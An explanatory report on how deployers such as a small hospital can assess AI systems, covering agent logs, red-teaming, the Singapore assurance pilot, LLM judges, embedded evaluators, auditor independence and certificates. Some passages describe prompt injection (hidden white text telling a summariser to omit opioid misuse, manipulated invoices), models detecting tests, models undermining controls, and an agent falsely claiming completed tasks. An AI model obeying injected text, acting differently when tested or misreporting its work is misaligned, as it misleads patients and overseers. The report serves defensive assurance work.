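Little is known about how many AI incidents deployers notice or report. Reporting rates for medical devices are low, so *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* considers adverse-event reports insufficient on their own. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about complaints and serious incidents involving generative AI. If staff report one error in 20, three reports represent about 60 errors, and a rise in reports may only mean that staff have become better at reporting. Reports are still valuable for finding failures that nobody thought to test for. They are most useful if they record the system version,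 the input, the output and what the user did next, because a vendor or shared registry would need these details to recognise the same fault elsewhere.

### What to log when an agent acts

When an agent takes actions, the final output is no longer enough to explain a failure. Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, set out what its logs should contain. If the hospital's summariser also ordered heart scans, the log for one order might look like this:

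| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| Version and instruction | Model and prompt version; "find overdue heart scans" |
| Information used | A cardiology letter and the list of booked scans |
| Plan and rejected options | Order a new scan; no existing booking to move |
| Action and exact parameters | Patient number, type of scan, date, and the doctor on whose behalf the agent acted |
| Response and outcome | The ordering system accepted the request; the scan took place |
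| Human involvement | The name of the person who approved it, or a note that nobody did |

The agent's developer has to build this logging, and the deployer has to configure it for its own work, set up alerts and protect the logs, which contain patient data and may reveal how to misuse the agent. The logs should be tamper-evident, meaning that any later alteration leaves a trace.

The agent's recorded reasoning can help an investigator, but it may not reflect what caused the action. The hospital should therefore compare the agent's log with the ordering system's records.

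## Work that needs an outside specialist

A 60-bed hospital rarely has the skills to plan attacks on an agent or trace a wrong order back through its logs. It lacks competence, the proven ability to carry out a particular assessment task correctly. Competence is separate from independence, which means having no stake in the result and not reporting to anyone who does. An assessor can have one without the other. The vendor's security team may know better than anyone how to attack the summariser, but it isn't independent, while an independent group such as a patients' association probably has no idea how to attack a language model.

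Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists expertise and independence as separate requirements for the organisations that assess its models. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, uses the term "supplementation" for outside assessments in which the assessor mainly adds skills or staff and does little checking of the developer's claims.

The hospital has to trust a tester more when the tester finds nothing, because it is then relying on the tester to have tried hard and known how. If the tester gets the summariser to reveal another patient's record, anyone can check the finding by repeating the attack.

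A specialist who is competent at one task may not be competent at another. A specialist testing firm gave the figure of 10,000 prompts for catching a very rare failure, which was a ninth of the number needed. A hospital should therefore ask for evidence of the particular skill it is paying for, such as an earlier report on a similar system.

### Tasks that exceed a typical deployer

Any employee can find some faults in a chatbot by typing hostile prompts. Red-teaming needs a specialist when the deployer wants to draw conclusions from failed attacks, because failure may only mean that the attacker was unskilled. PRISM Eval, a testing firm, used an automated tool to attack Changi Airport's visitor chatbot thousands of times across six areas of content safety. AIDX, another testing firm, based its attacks on Fourtitude's chatbot on examples specific to Malaysian religion, race and culture, which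 a general list of offensive questions would largely miss. Some testers prefer to keep their methods secret, so a buyer may find it hard to judge how thorough they were.

Security testing also covers the software around the model, including who can access the model and which records it can open. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that the model will read. For example, a referral letter could contain a line of white text that tells the summariser to leave out a history of opioid misuse. The hospital's IT staff know how to protect a network, but they may never have considered that a letter could carry an attack. The tester also needs the vendor's permission.

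An agent's individual steps need testing, as well as its end result. Suppose an agent completes a task in five steps, and each goes right 98% of the time. If the errors are independent and any one of them spoils the result, the task succeeds only about 90% of the time. Testing only the end result would reveal the failures but not which step to repair. The firm Advai used its knowledge of what each step passed to the next to refine its attacks on Checkmate, a scam and fact-checking service. Such work requires someone who can read detailed logs, write test code and build stand-ins for the connected software.

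The difficulty of statistical design is easy to underestimate. A hospital can use the 3/n rule without help, but the rule does not cover test cases that resemble one another or comparisons between many subgroups. If staff test 20 subgroups at the usual 5% level, there is about a 64% chance that at least one will look better or worse than the rest even if there are no real differences. If a tester writes five versions of each of 100 questions and treats all 500 results as independent, the calculated margin of error can be less than half as wide as it should be.

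Designing an LLM judge, a language model that grades another system's outputs, requires knowledge of both language models and statistics. Staff with neither can easily build a judge that gives convincing but wrong scores.

### Singapore's pilot

The fullest account of specialists working for deployers comes from Singapore's 2025 Global AI Assurance Pilot. According to the AI Verify Foundation, about half of the pilot's 17 deployers and 16 testing firms were based in Singapore and the rest in eight other places. Five of the deployers were more like vendors, since they intended their applications for clients. All but one of the applications were already live, at least for a limited group of users, so most of the tests were too late to serve as acceptance tests.

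The testers used four methods, often more than one per application.

| Method | Applications | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation of unusual cases | 10 | Resaro added missing values, wrong numbers and logical errors to 100 queries for an anti-money-laundering assistant |
| Test data made for the application | 9 | Verify AI had a language model write questions from the document behind a road safety chatbot |
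| Red-teaming | 7 | Vulcan tried to make a manufacturer's chatbot reveal trade secrets |
| Standard benchmarks | 5 | AIDX ran general content-safety questions on a health chatbot |

Standard benchmarks were useful for general risks such as offensive content, but testers did not use them to check answers drawn from a deployer's own documents. In a case study of the health chatbot, the AI Verify Foundation (2025) concludes that fixed test sets cannot capture how an application behaves in its own setting.

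Many teams spent 50 to 100 hours on the work over two to four weeks, though a few projects took hundreds of hours. Deciding what to test took so much of the time that most tests had only a few hundred cases. PRISM Eval and Verify AI were exceptions, running tens of thousands of cases, or even hundreds of thousands. Running the models apparently cost little.

Test data were the most common problem, affecting 13 of the 17 projects. Some past records needed new labels, and testers could not always see confidential data. Five projects had trouble with the application's technical interface, and four could not see enough of its intermediate steps. Another four struggled to get time with the deployer's experts. Hiring a specialist therefore saves doctors less time than it saves the IT department, because an outside firm still needs doctors to define a good answer.

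### The Changi General Hospital case

Changi General Hospital built an application that summarises reports of colonoscopies and tissue samples and recommends how to follow up each patient. It ran on a fine-tuned version of Claude. The hospital had been grading the summaries with a free scoring program and wanted to know whether it could trust the scores enough to stop checking every case by hand. The AI Verify Foundation (2025) describes how the hospital and the testing firm Softserve went about this:

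1. The hospital chose to test for wrong facts and for recommendations that departed from the American guideline it follows.
2. It prepared about 100 anonymised reports from past patients, with reference answers from its experts. Each answer contained eight facts, such as the number and size of the polyps, and the correct recommendation.
3. It changed the application's prompt slightly so that the eight facts came out in a fixed format that a program could read.
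4. Softserve turned the guideline into a short program.
5. Test A compared the application's facts with the reference facts, and Test B compared the recommendations.
6. Test C looked for contradictions, such as a size for the largest adenoma (a type of polyp) in a patient with none.
7. Test D checked the application's recommendation against the programmed guideline.
8. Test E would have looked for contradictions in the reference answers, but nobody ran it during the pilot.

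The two teams spent about 30 hours on the project. The scores are confidential, but the case study reports that the recommendation was sometimes right even when Test A had found a wrong fact. A recommendation can depend on several criteria, so one mistake does not always change it. A test of the recommendation alone would have passed these cases, although the same mistake could lead to the wrong follow-up for another patient. The programmed guideline also did not cover some unusual cases, so a mismatch in Test D could be Softserve's error.

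The quality of the reference answers is less clear. The case study describes them as the experts' work but also implies that someone extracted the facts one at a time, which it calls significantly more accurate than the application's method. The pilot's main report notes that an LLM extracted facts for the evaluation. If software produced some of the reference facts, a disagreement does not show whether the application or the reference answer was wrong, and Test E would have been a useful check.

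The hospital could take the third step because it had built the application, but the 60-bed hospital would have to ask its vendor to change the prompt.

The pilot shows that outside firms can test real applications within weeks. It does not show that the tests made the applications safer or were worth the money, because the organisers saw no test results and had no comparison group of deployers that tested alone.

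### Later cases from the sandbox

*Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI policies, describes the continuing programme that followed the pilot in July 2025. According to the AI Verify Foundation, the programme had supported tests of 30 applications by May 2026. By then, Singapore had also announced an accreditation scheme for testers.

Fourtitude returned with a different tester, Dynamo AI, and concluded that an organisation cannot copy guardrails, the filters on a model's inputs and outputs, from one setting to another. *AI Assurance* lists religion, royalty, politics and race among the sensitivities they tested. The filters supplied with a chatbot may likewise not suit a bank's customers. Language also matters. KBTG, a Thai company, had its internal chatbot tested in Thai, English, a mixture of the two, and Thai written in Roman letters.

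Fixing one fault in an AI system can cause another. Knovel Engineering tested a voicebot that plays patients for medical students in Singapore, asking the same 29 questions in warm, neutral and curt voices. After the school made changes, the voicebot resisted prompt injection better, but its handling of English and Chinese became less stable. A contract with a tester should therefore include a second round of testing after the repairs.

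Knovel also tested accounting agents that remember how they classified earlier transactions. It had to check whether a manipulated invoice could affect how the agents classified later ones, which testing single documents would not show. The isolated attacks did not spread beyond the document that carried them. Knovel spent 25 days on this test and the accounting company spent three. Testing the voicebot took Knovel 30 days. At eight hours a day, the two tests took Knovel alone 200 and 240 hours, compared with 50 to 100 hours for both sides together in many of the pilot projects.

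### LLM judges

Of the 17 pilot projects in the AI Verify Foundation's report, either 13 or 14 used an LLM judge (the report's text and table give different counts). The tester writes a prompt that describes a requirement, such as not promising a refund, and the judge passes or fails each output. It can grade far more outputs than people have time to read.

Leigh Bates of PwC, in a guest article in that report, warns that a judge depends heavily on its prompt and that its reasoning is hard to inspect. The judge may also be biased if it uses the same model as the system it grades, though PwC has not observed this in its own assessments. As the usual safeguard, experts grade a sample of the same outputs. Shahul E.S. of Ragas recommends choosing one to three qualities to grade and recording a reason for each verdict, since the reasons help improve the judge.

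The experts' grades also make it possible to correct the judge's score. Let s be the share of real failures that the judge catches, f the share of good outputs that it wrongly flags, and p the true failure rate. The share of all outputs that it flags is then

q = s × p + f × (1 − p)

and solving for p gives

p = (q − f) / (s − f).

Suppose a judge catches 90% of failures, wrongly flags 5% of good outputs and reports that 8% of outputs fail. The true rate is (8 − 5) / (90 − 5), or about 3.5%. For 1,000 outputs, the numbers are roughly these:

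| | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real failures | 32 | 3 | 35 |
| Good outputs | 48 | 917 | 965 |
| Total | 80 | 920 | 1,000 |

Most of the flags are wrong because failures are rare, just as most alerts for a rare disease are wrong. This judge's estimate of the failure rate is too high when the true rate is below one third and too low when it is above that.

The accuracy of the correction depends on the estimates behind it. If experts grade 100 outputs as good and the judge wrongly flags five of them, the true value of f could be between about 2% and 11%. The corrected failure rate could then be between zero and nearly 7%. With 1,000 good outputs and 50 wrong flags, the range for the corrected rate narrows to about 1.8% to 4.9%, which still excludes the uncertainty in the other two figures.

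A small organisation can avoid much of this calculation if its staff read all 80 flagged outputs and a random 200 of the 920 that passed, or 280 in total. If they confirm 32 failures among the flagged outputs and find none in the sample, the failure rate among the passed outputs is probably below 1.5%, or about 14 outputs. The total is then probably between 32 and 46 failures per 1,000 outputs.

The judge's error rates apply only to the judge, application and kind of output that the experts graded. If the vendor changes the application so that it makes subtler mistakes, the judge may catch fewer of them, so the experts have to grade a new sample. For some tasks, a simple program is better than an LLM judge. Softserve, for example, did not need an LLM to decide whether a recommendation followed the guideline.

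### The Carnegie Mellon framework

A test of outputs cannot show whether anyone needed the system in the first place. The framework by Kim and colleagues also examines how an organisation planned, built and introduced it. The framework has four components:

- A responsibility matrix sets out which people should take part at each stage, from the first idea to monitoring. It covers leaders, designers, developers, deployers, users and affected communities.
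- An interview protocol contains questions for each of these groups.
- A maturity matrix grades each stage as lagging, basic, intermediate or industry-leading, with separate grades for the process and its outcome.
- A report template leads to one of four overall grades. One of them is that the assessor had too little access to judge, which prevents a lack of evidence from passing as a good result.

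The researchers tried the framework on two systems in organisations with more than 1,000 employees. They interviewed four people about a private firm's tool for tagging business documents, which the firm had already retired, and seven about a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, which was still in testing. They also interviewed six experts in assurance, auditing or governance, most of them from finance and the car industry.

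The interviews revealed problems that a performance test would have missed. The document tool was built because managers wanted to show they were doing something with AI, and its designer said the team had made "something that no one was asking for". A user of the housing tool wanted to know how it affected applicants but had no way to find out. That project had gone through three teams, so some knowledge of the early decisions was probably lost. Kim and colleagues sensibly conclude that an organisation with a small budget may gain most from assurance at the planning stage, before it has spent much on the system.

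The experts thought the framework was complete and fairly easy to learn, though one called it too high-level. Three wanted changes for companies that use other firms' models, as hospitals and banks usually do. One expert could not imagine any organisation they had worked with submitting to third-party assurance.

Kim and colleagues did not collect the systems' data, performance results or documentation, so they did not properly test the half of the framework that grades outcomes. They applied the framework themselves, to only two systems, and did not check whether anyone acted on the findings. They also did not compare it with another method, so an experienced consultant might have found the same problems without it. The research received money from a centre sponsored by PwC, which took part in the Singapore pilot as a tester. The framework is a reasonable interview guide for an outside assessor,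 but the evidence does not show that its grades predict how well a system works.

### What different levels of access allow

An assessor's conclusions depend on what it can see. The table uses the hospital's summariser as an example.

| Access | What the assessor can do | What it can conclude | What it still cannot tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Enter records and read the summaries | How often the tool fails on such cases | Why it fails |
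| Logs | See which notes the tool retrieved, and the version and prompt it used | Which step probably caused a failure | Why the model responded as it did |
| Internals | Examine the code, the model and its training data | Whether the model had seen the test material; where a fault may recur | How staff run and change the system |
| Staff and documents | Interview engineers; read internal tests and incident reports | Whether the vendor's evidence supports its claims | Whether practice matches the documents |

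An assessor with one kind of access does not necessarily have the others. The Frontier Model Forum points out that documents describe the intended design, which may differ from the system in operation. An assessor who reads every document but never runs the tool could miss an obvious fault.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why testing a finished model is not enough. Some serious risks arise while the developer is still using the model internally. Many serious risks also depend on the controls around the model. A model may also detect that it is being tested, which would make good behaviour in the test weaker evidence of good behaviour in use. The argument is sound, although Apollo has an interest in it because it does this kind of work and wants more access.

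METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed part of a risk report by Anthropic. METR saw a draft of the company's internal review and five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of the report, and it received staff answers to more than two dozen questions. This allowed METR to examine the reasoning behind the report, which nobody could do from the model's outputs alone.

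A specialist hired by the 60-bed hospital gets at most the access that the hospital can give, which usually means outputs and perhaps some logs. With that access, the specialist can measure omissions, try prompt injections and compare versions, but cannot examine the training data or learn about faults at other hospitals. The specialist also cannot rule out harmful behaviour that only an unusual trigger would set off, because they do not know which trigger to try. Paying the same specialist more would not solve these problems, because the vendor and the model's developer hold the missing information.

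### How far to rely on assessments at the model's developer

Outside assessors have recently begun working inside two of the leading developers. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has company equipment, office space and access to internal tools. Сизов's Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026) adds that Anthropic cannot veto METR's publications. Anthropic can demand redactions in narrow categories such as customer data, and METR may say publicly whether it considers them justified.

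OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its assessors. Six people from Apollo will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the controls placed on them or on their successors, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and similar behaviour.

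OpenAI's chief executive promised employee-level access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the programme much more restrictive. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that it falls short, though he considers the assessors credible and their investigations valuable. Apollo may explain the limits of its work publicly, which will help readers judge how far to rely on its findings.

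For a hospital or bank, the more important limit is what these assessments cover. METR's review of Anthropic's report concerned the risk of catastrophe from models that automate AI research. The Frontier Model Forum's guidance on outside assessments excludes general performance and compliance with regulations. These programmes do not measure the rate of everyday errors, such as summaries that leave out a patient's allergy.

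A deployer can reasonably use such an assessment as evidence about the developer's safety claims, which the deployer could not check itself. It should first find out whether the assessor examined the model version that the vendor uses. It should also find out whether the assessed safeguards operate in the vendor's product, because the vendor may access the model through a different service with different filters.

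A developer-level assessment is more useful to a deployer when it finds a problem than when it finds none. If Transluce found that a model sometimes claimed to have completed tasks it had not done, a hospital whose agent orders heart scans would know to check the agent's log against the ordering system more often. If Transluce found no such problem, the hospital would still need to check a sample of orders, because the assessment did not cover the vendor's prompt or the link to the ordering system.

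## Independence of assessors and the meaning of certificates

A hospital that relies on someone else's assessment needs to know what the assessor stood to lose by reporting a fault. An assessor's independence depends on who chooses it, who pays it, who can dismiss it and who can stop it from publishing its findings.

If a vendor hires a testing firm to examine its summariser, the vendor usually holds all four powers. If the 60-bed hospital hires the firm instead, the vendor loses its influence, but the department that wants the tool may gain some. The powers can also be split between parties. Anthropic, for example, chose METR as an assessor but cannot veto what it publishes.

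The usual argument against letting the assessed party hold these powers applies even if assessors are honest. Vendors want good reports, and over time they learn which assessors are lenient and rehire them, so strict assessors lose work. Even a conscientious firm may start to give its clients the benefit of the doubt on close calls.

An assessor has reason to protect its reputation where readers can find out that a report was wrong, because a report from a firm known to be lenient is worth little. Defenders of the present arrangement can fairly point to this, but a buyer of an AI system often can't find out without repeating the test. Credit ratings offer some evidence that who pays matters even among well-known firms. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison of two agencies that rated the same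 companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more where the agency paid by the companies had more business at stake.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The strongest evidence comes from the trial that Duflo and colleagues ran with the environmental regulator of Gujarat, a heavily industrial state in India. Since 1996, highly polluting plants there have had to hire an auditor to measure their emissions three times a year and report to the regulator. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but doing the work properly at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

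The trial covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly assigned about half of them to a reformed system for two years.

| | Ordinary audits | Reformed audits |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, by lot |
| Who paid | The plant | A central fund, at a fixed 45,000 rupees |
| Repeat measurements | None that auditors expected | Unannounced, on a random 20% of readings |
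| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, a fee of 35,000 to 52,500 rupees |
| Gap between reported and measured compliance | 29 percentage points | 5 percentage points |

The last row comes from technical staff at engineering colleges, who repeated the auditors' measurements in both groups. Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that about 85% of readings met the legal limit, but only 56% did in the repeat measurements. For soot and dust from boilers, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit, compared with 59% in the repeat measurements. Many of the values auditors reported were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention.

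Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more pollution where the new rules applied, so the improvement did not come simply from better firms joining the reformed system. The plants also responded by polluting less. Six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group. Almost all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which were most likely to lose their electricity supply if the regulator learned how much they polluted. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed.

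The trial shows that incentives can change what auditors report, but not that payment alone was responsible, because the researchers changed four things at once. They doubt that higher fees would have achieved much without the repeat measurements, since auditors could have taken the money without changing their reports. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which is some evidence that the bonus had its own effect, but the researchers did not randomise its timing.

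The conflict of interest is the same when a vendor pays for an AI assessment, but two differences limit how far the Gujarat result applies. Gujarat's auditors reported to a regulator that could close a plant, whereas the vendor may be the only one to see a poor report on a summariser. The measurement was also much simpler, since anyone with the right equipment can repeat a reading of sulphur dioxide. An AI tester who wants to please a client can choose easy cases or a generous definition of a correct answer, without inventing any results. A second tester who reran the same test would get the same flattering score, so the second tester has to choose some of the cases to detect this leniency.

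Repeat checks are a cheap protection against false or careless scoring. Suppose a testing firm grades 100 summaries for a hospital and passes ten that it should have failed. If a doctor regrades a random 20 of them, the sample has about a 90% chance of including at least one of the ten. If the firm wrongly passed only three, the chance is about 49%. The hospital can tell the firm about the recheck beforehand and set the fee before anyone sees a result.

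### New York City's bias audits

The best-documented attempt to make outside AI audits compulsory is New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021*, which the city has enforced since July 2023. It covers software that plays a large part in deciding whom to hire or promote. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) explains that an employer may not use such a tool unless the tool has had a bias audit and the employer has given the required notices. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) adds that the audit must be annual, the employer must publish a summary, and fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day.

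The auditor must be independent, and the city's rules exclude anyone who helped build or distribute the tool or who has a financial interest in the employer or vendor. But the employer or vendor still chooses and pays the auditor.

The central measure is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group. If the tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.8. As a rule of thumb, American regulators treat ratios below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. The law sets no pass mark, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool.

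Few employers have published anything. Wright and colleagues, in *Null Compliance* (2024), searched systematically for audits and found 13 separate reports and 13 notices to applicants. They could not tell how many employers were breaking the law, because each employer largely decides for itself whether the law covers its software. Under the city's rules, the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule a human judgement. An employer whose recruiters also read every application can argue that it does none of these things.

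In a later and larger study, *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit published up to November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports from 31 organisations, covering about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. They could find a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023.

In 53% of the audits, the auditors published an impact ratio below 0.8 for at least one group. These unfavourable results are some evidence against the simplest version of the leniency argument. One reason auditors published them may be that the city prescribes the calculation, which leaves auditors less room to please a client.

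About one report in six used test data instead of records from real applicants. In one audit, the auditor had a program generate random scores for invented applicants, and in another the test data gave every group the same selection rate, so neither audit could show how the tool treats real people. An auditor may also combine records from several employers, so a company can publish an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants. Such an audit has little local validity, even if the auditor was honest.

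In 83% of the audits, data were also missing on the race or sex of some applicants. If these applicants had resembled those whose details were known, 28% of the impact ratios would have been below 0.8, but 70% could have been if they had all belonged to a single group. One auditor still gave tools a "pass" when it lacked these details for the vast majority of applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

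In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reported that New York City was not effectively enforcing its law requiring bias audits of hiring tools. According to DLA Piper, the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. They also phoned the city's helpline with test complaints about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached the department.

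All 32 companies had already published an audit, so no review of them could have found an employer that published nothing. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that DCWP accepted ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI, a consultancy that sells these audits and produced a fifth of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues found, so stricter enforcement would probably bring it more business.

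The department has since become more active. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a larger budget, a new research and analytics division and a new commissioner with a record of aggressive enforcement. The law firm counts algorithmic decisions among the department's priorities and advises companies to list the hiring tools they use.

New York's rules deal with an auditor's ties to its client but include none of the repeat checks that Gujarat's reform relied on. If the city reran the calculations for a random fifth of the audits using the original records, auditors would have a reason to take more care. The city would first need a list of the audits. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers submit every audit to a public register, which would also stop them from replacing an old report with a new one at the same web address.

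### How to read a certificate

Buyers often see a certificate rather than the report behind it. To interpret the certificate, they have to find out what the assessor examined, against which criteria, when, and how thoroughly.

A certificate may cover an organisation, a process, a product or a person, and sales material can blur the difference. A vendor certified for its management practices may advertise a "certified AI platform". The criteria matter as much as what was assessed, because a certificate is easy to get when the standard is undemanding. The date shows whether the assessment came before the system's latest update.

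Accountants grade assurance by how thorough the checks are. In a limited assurance engagement, the assessor does fairly modest checks and reports that it saw nothing to suggest a claim is wrong. For reasonable assurance, it has to do enough work to state that the claim is right. If an AI certificate has no such grade, the buyer can ask how many cases or records the assessor examined, or how many interviews it held.

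| Document | What the assessor examined | Criteria | What a buyer or patient still cannot tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | The vendor's management of AI | An international standard | How often the product fails |
| Joint Commission certification | A hospital's governance of AI | Standards in five areas | Whether a particular tool works there |
| New York bias audit | A hiring tool, perhaps on other employers' data | A formula without a pass mark | Whether the tool picks good candidates |
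| Accreditation of a testing firm | The firm's competence and impartiality | The accreditor's requirements | Whether it tested this product well |

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is a standard for AI management systems, which are the policies, roles and routines an organisation uses to control how it develops or uses AI. A certified organisation must assess the risks and effects of its AI systems, set objectives, carry out internal audits and correct any problems found. A certificate normally lasts three years, and the certifier makes a shorter visit each year.

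For the 60-bed hospital, a vendor's certificate is evidence that the vendor has a procedure for handling changes and that an outsider has looked at whether staff follow it. This matters because most of the hospital's later problems would start with an unannounced change. But a vendor could meet the standard with a summariser that leaves out one allergy in 20, as long as the vendor had assessed the risk and followed its own procedures. The hospital should also read the certificate's scope, which may cover only one office or product line, and ask for the statement of applicability, which lists the standard's controls that the vendor applies.

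The Joint Commission's voluntary certification, launched in 2026, examines the organisation that uses AI. Hooper Lundy & Bookman (2026), a health law firm, lists the programme's five areas as governance, data management, risk and bias reduction, monitoring and validation, and transparency and training. The firm states that the programme does not certify individual AI products or judge whether a use is appropriate.

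Hackensack Meridian Health, the largest health network in New Jersey, announced that it was the first to earn the certification. In its press release, the network says that it evaluates and monitors its tools for safety, performance and bias, but it gives no results. A patient there can reasonably conclude that someone is responsible for checking the AI tools. The patient's doctor would still need the figures for the sepsis alert to learn whether it works.

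Preparing for this kind of certification could also help a small hospital because it forces the hospital to decide who approves a tool, who monitors it and who can switch it off, which it can do without a data scientist. The danger is that managers treat the certificate as a substitute for the tests. The Joint Commission could reduce that danger by asking each hospital to show the complete test record for two or three tools that the surveyor picks on the day.

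### Who checks the assessors

The UK's national accreditation body, UKAS, checks certifiers and testing laboratories. Accreditation bodies in different countries examine one another under international agreements, so there is no final authority. Instead, organisations at each level have something to lose if another body finds their work poor.

In fathomai's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, Patrick Sullivan of A-LIGN, which sells compliance audits, defends this system. He accepts that "there will always be the perception of loss of impartiality" when clients pay, and sees accreditors as the ones who keep audit firms to the rules. Accreditors also charge fees, so the conflict remains. It is weaker in the UK because UKAS is the only national accreditation body, and a certifier that dislikes its decision cannot hire a domestic competitor.

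ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that certify organisations against ISO/IEC 42001, including what auditors must know about AI and how much time an audit needs. Without such rules, a certifier could send an auditor who knows information security but has never examined a machine-learning system. Unaccredited bodies also issue certificates, so a buyer should check whether the certifier is accredited. UKAS runs a public search service, CertCheck, for certificates from accredited bodies.

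ISO/IEC 42006 covers bodies that certify management systems, so it does not help a hospital that wants to hire a firm to attack its summariser. Shea Brown, who heads the assurance firm BABL AI, told fathomai that clients cannot tell from outside whether a company can do this kind of work. Britain and Singapore have responded to that problem differently.

The UK government compared three options in September 2025: certifying or registering individual professionals, certifying the processes they use, and accrediting their firms. It chose to start with professionals. It reasoned that assurance firms' services vary so much that general requirements would be hard to write, and that there are still too few standards. Certifying a process could also fix methods in place while they are still developing and suggest a consensus that does not exist. It can also be slow. Approval under the Common Criteria,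 an international scheme for certifying secure computer products, took six months to a year on average, and many firms did not take part because of the cost.

The UK is moving cautiously even on its preferred option, as the government thinks it may be too early for a regulated professional body. It planned a consortium that would spend its first year on a voluntary code of ethics, a list of the skills assessors need and a map of the information they require. Certification of individuals would come later, perhaps starting with auditors. The roadmap still leaves some room for accreditation. UKAS was already piloting it for bodies that certify against ISO/IEC 42001, and the government considered accredited certification of firms' management systems perhaps the most feasible way to raise their quality in the near term.

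AI Verify Foundation's *Real applications. Real testing. Real trust. Real impact* (2026) reports that Singapore's digital minister announced the AI Tester Accreditation Programme on 18 May 2026. The programme is meant to recognise competent testing firms, help deployers find them and set out what good testing involves. The foundation names six interested firms, including PwC, Resaro and Vulcan, but gives no criteria that a firm must meet. Several of the six had already tested applications in Singapore's pilot or the sandbox that followed it, so the organisers had seen how they work.

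The two policies conflict less than they seem to. The UK is trying to define a whole profession, including people who review governance and social effects, while Singapore deals only with technical testing, where competence is easier to establish. Singapore's approach looks more useful for a hospital that needs a tester next year. A certified individual may still work for a firm that allows too little time for the job, and the hospital's contract is with the firm.

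A review of a firm's documents would show that it has a method, but an accreditor would learn more about the firm's competence by giving every applicant the same chatbot with 20 planted faults and counting how many each one finds. The accreditor would have to change the faults regularly, since firms would learn them. If the accreditor published the counts, buyers could also see which firms were good at which kind of test.

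### Licensed verification organisations

Some advocates in the United States want states to license private organisations to verify AI systems. A developer could choose to submit its system to one of them and would receive some legal protection in return. California's Senate Bill 813, introduced in 2025, would have let the state's attorney general designate such organisations. The original version would also have let developers use certification as a defence in lawsuits over injury or property damage. The bill did not become law in 2025. A company that describes itself as a licensed verifier should be able to name the statute that authorises its licence and the official who granted it.

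Licensing private bodies is attractive because they could hire specialists whom governments struggle to recruit, while the state would set the goals and could withdraw a licence. DCWP's review of the 32 companies shows how poorly a public agency can examine technical reports when it doesn't use the expertise available to it.

Gujarat already had licensed auditors. The regulator certified them and reviewed each team every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, a firm could serve the same plant for no more than three years in a row, and anyone who filed false reports risked losing the certificate. The 29-point gap arose under these rules. A licence does little if the assessed company still picks the verifier and nobody repeats the measurements. Legal protection would also make a favourable report more valuable, giving developers a stronger reason to look for a lenient verifier.

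Many people calling for more formal arrangements would earn money from them. The executives fathomai interviewed want accreditation, common standards and clearer liability for assessors, and all of them run or work for firms in this market. BABL AI, for example, produced 16% of the New York audit reports in the sample that Gerchick and colleagues collected. They may still be right, since the UK government, which doesn't sell audits, also found that buyers cannot judge the quality of the services on offer. But their financial interest is a reason to look closely at any proposal that increases demand for assessments without making bad ones easier to catch. A state that licenses verifiers could assign them to developers at random, pay them from a common fund and have a second body retest a sample of the systems they approve.

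## Powers only regulators have and duties deployers cannot hand over

Authority is the legal power to make organisations do things they have not agreed to, such as opening their files or taking a faulty product off the market. A licence may make an assessor more trustworthy, but it does not give the assessor this power over vendors. A regulator with authority over vendors may be able to set a threshold that every product must meet, bar a product, investigate the same fault at many companies, or compel vendors to disclose information. Accountability is the duty to answer for harm by explaining what happened and bearing the consequences.

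A contract with an assessor binds only those who sign it, so it gives the assessor no authority over anyone else. The 60-bed hospital can pay an assessor to inspect the vendor's record of changes, but the vendor may refuse to show it. The company that developed the underlying model probably has no dealings with the hospital or the assessor.

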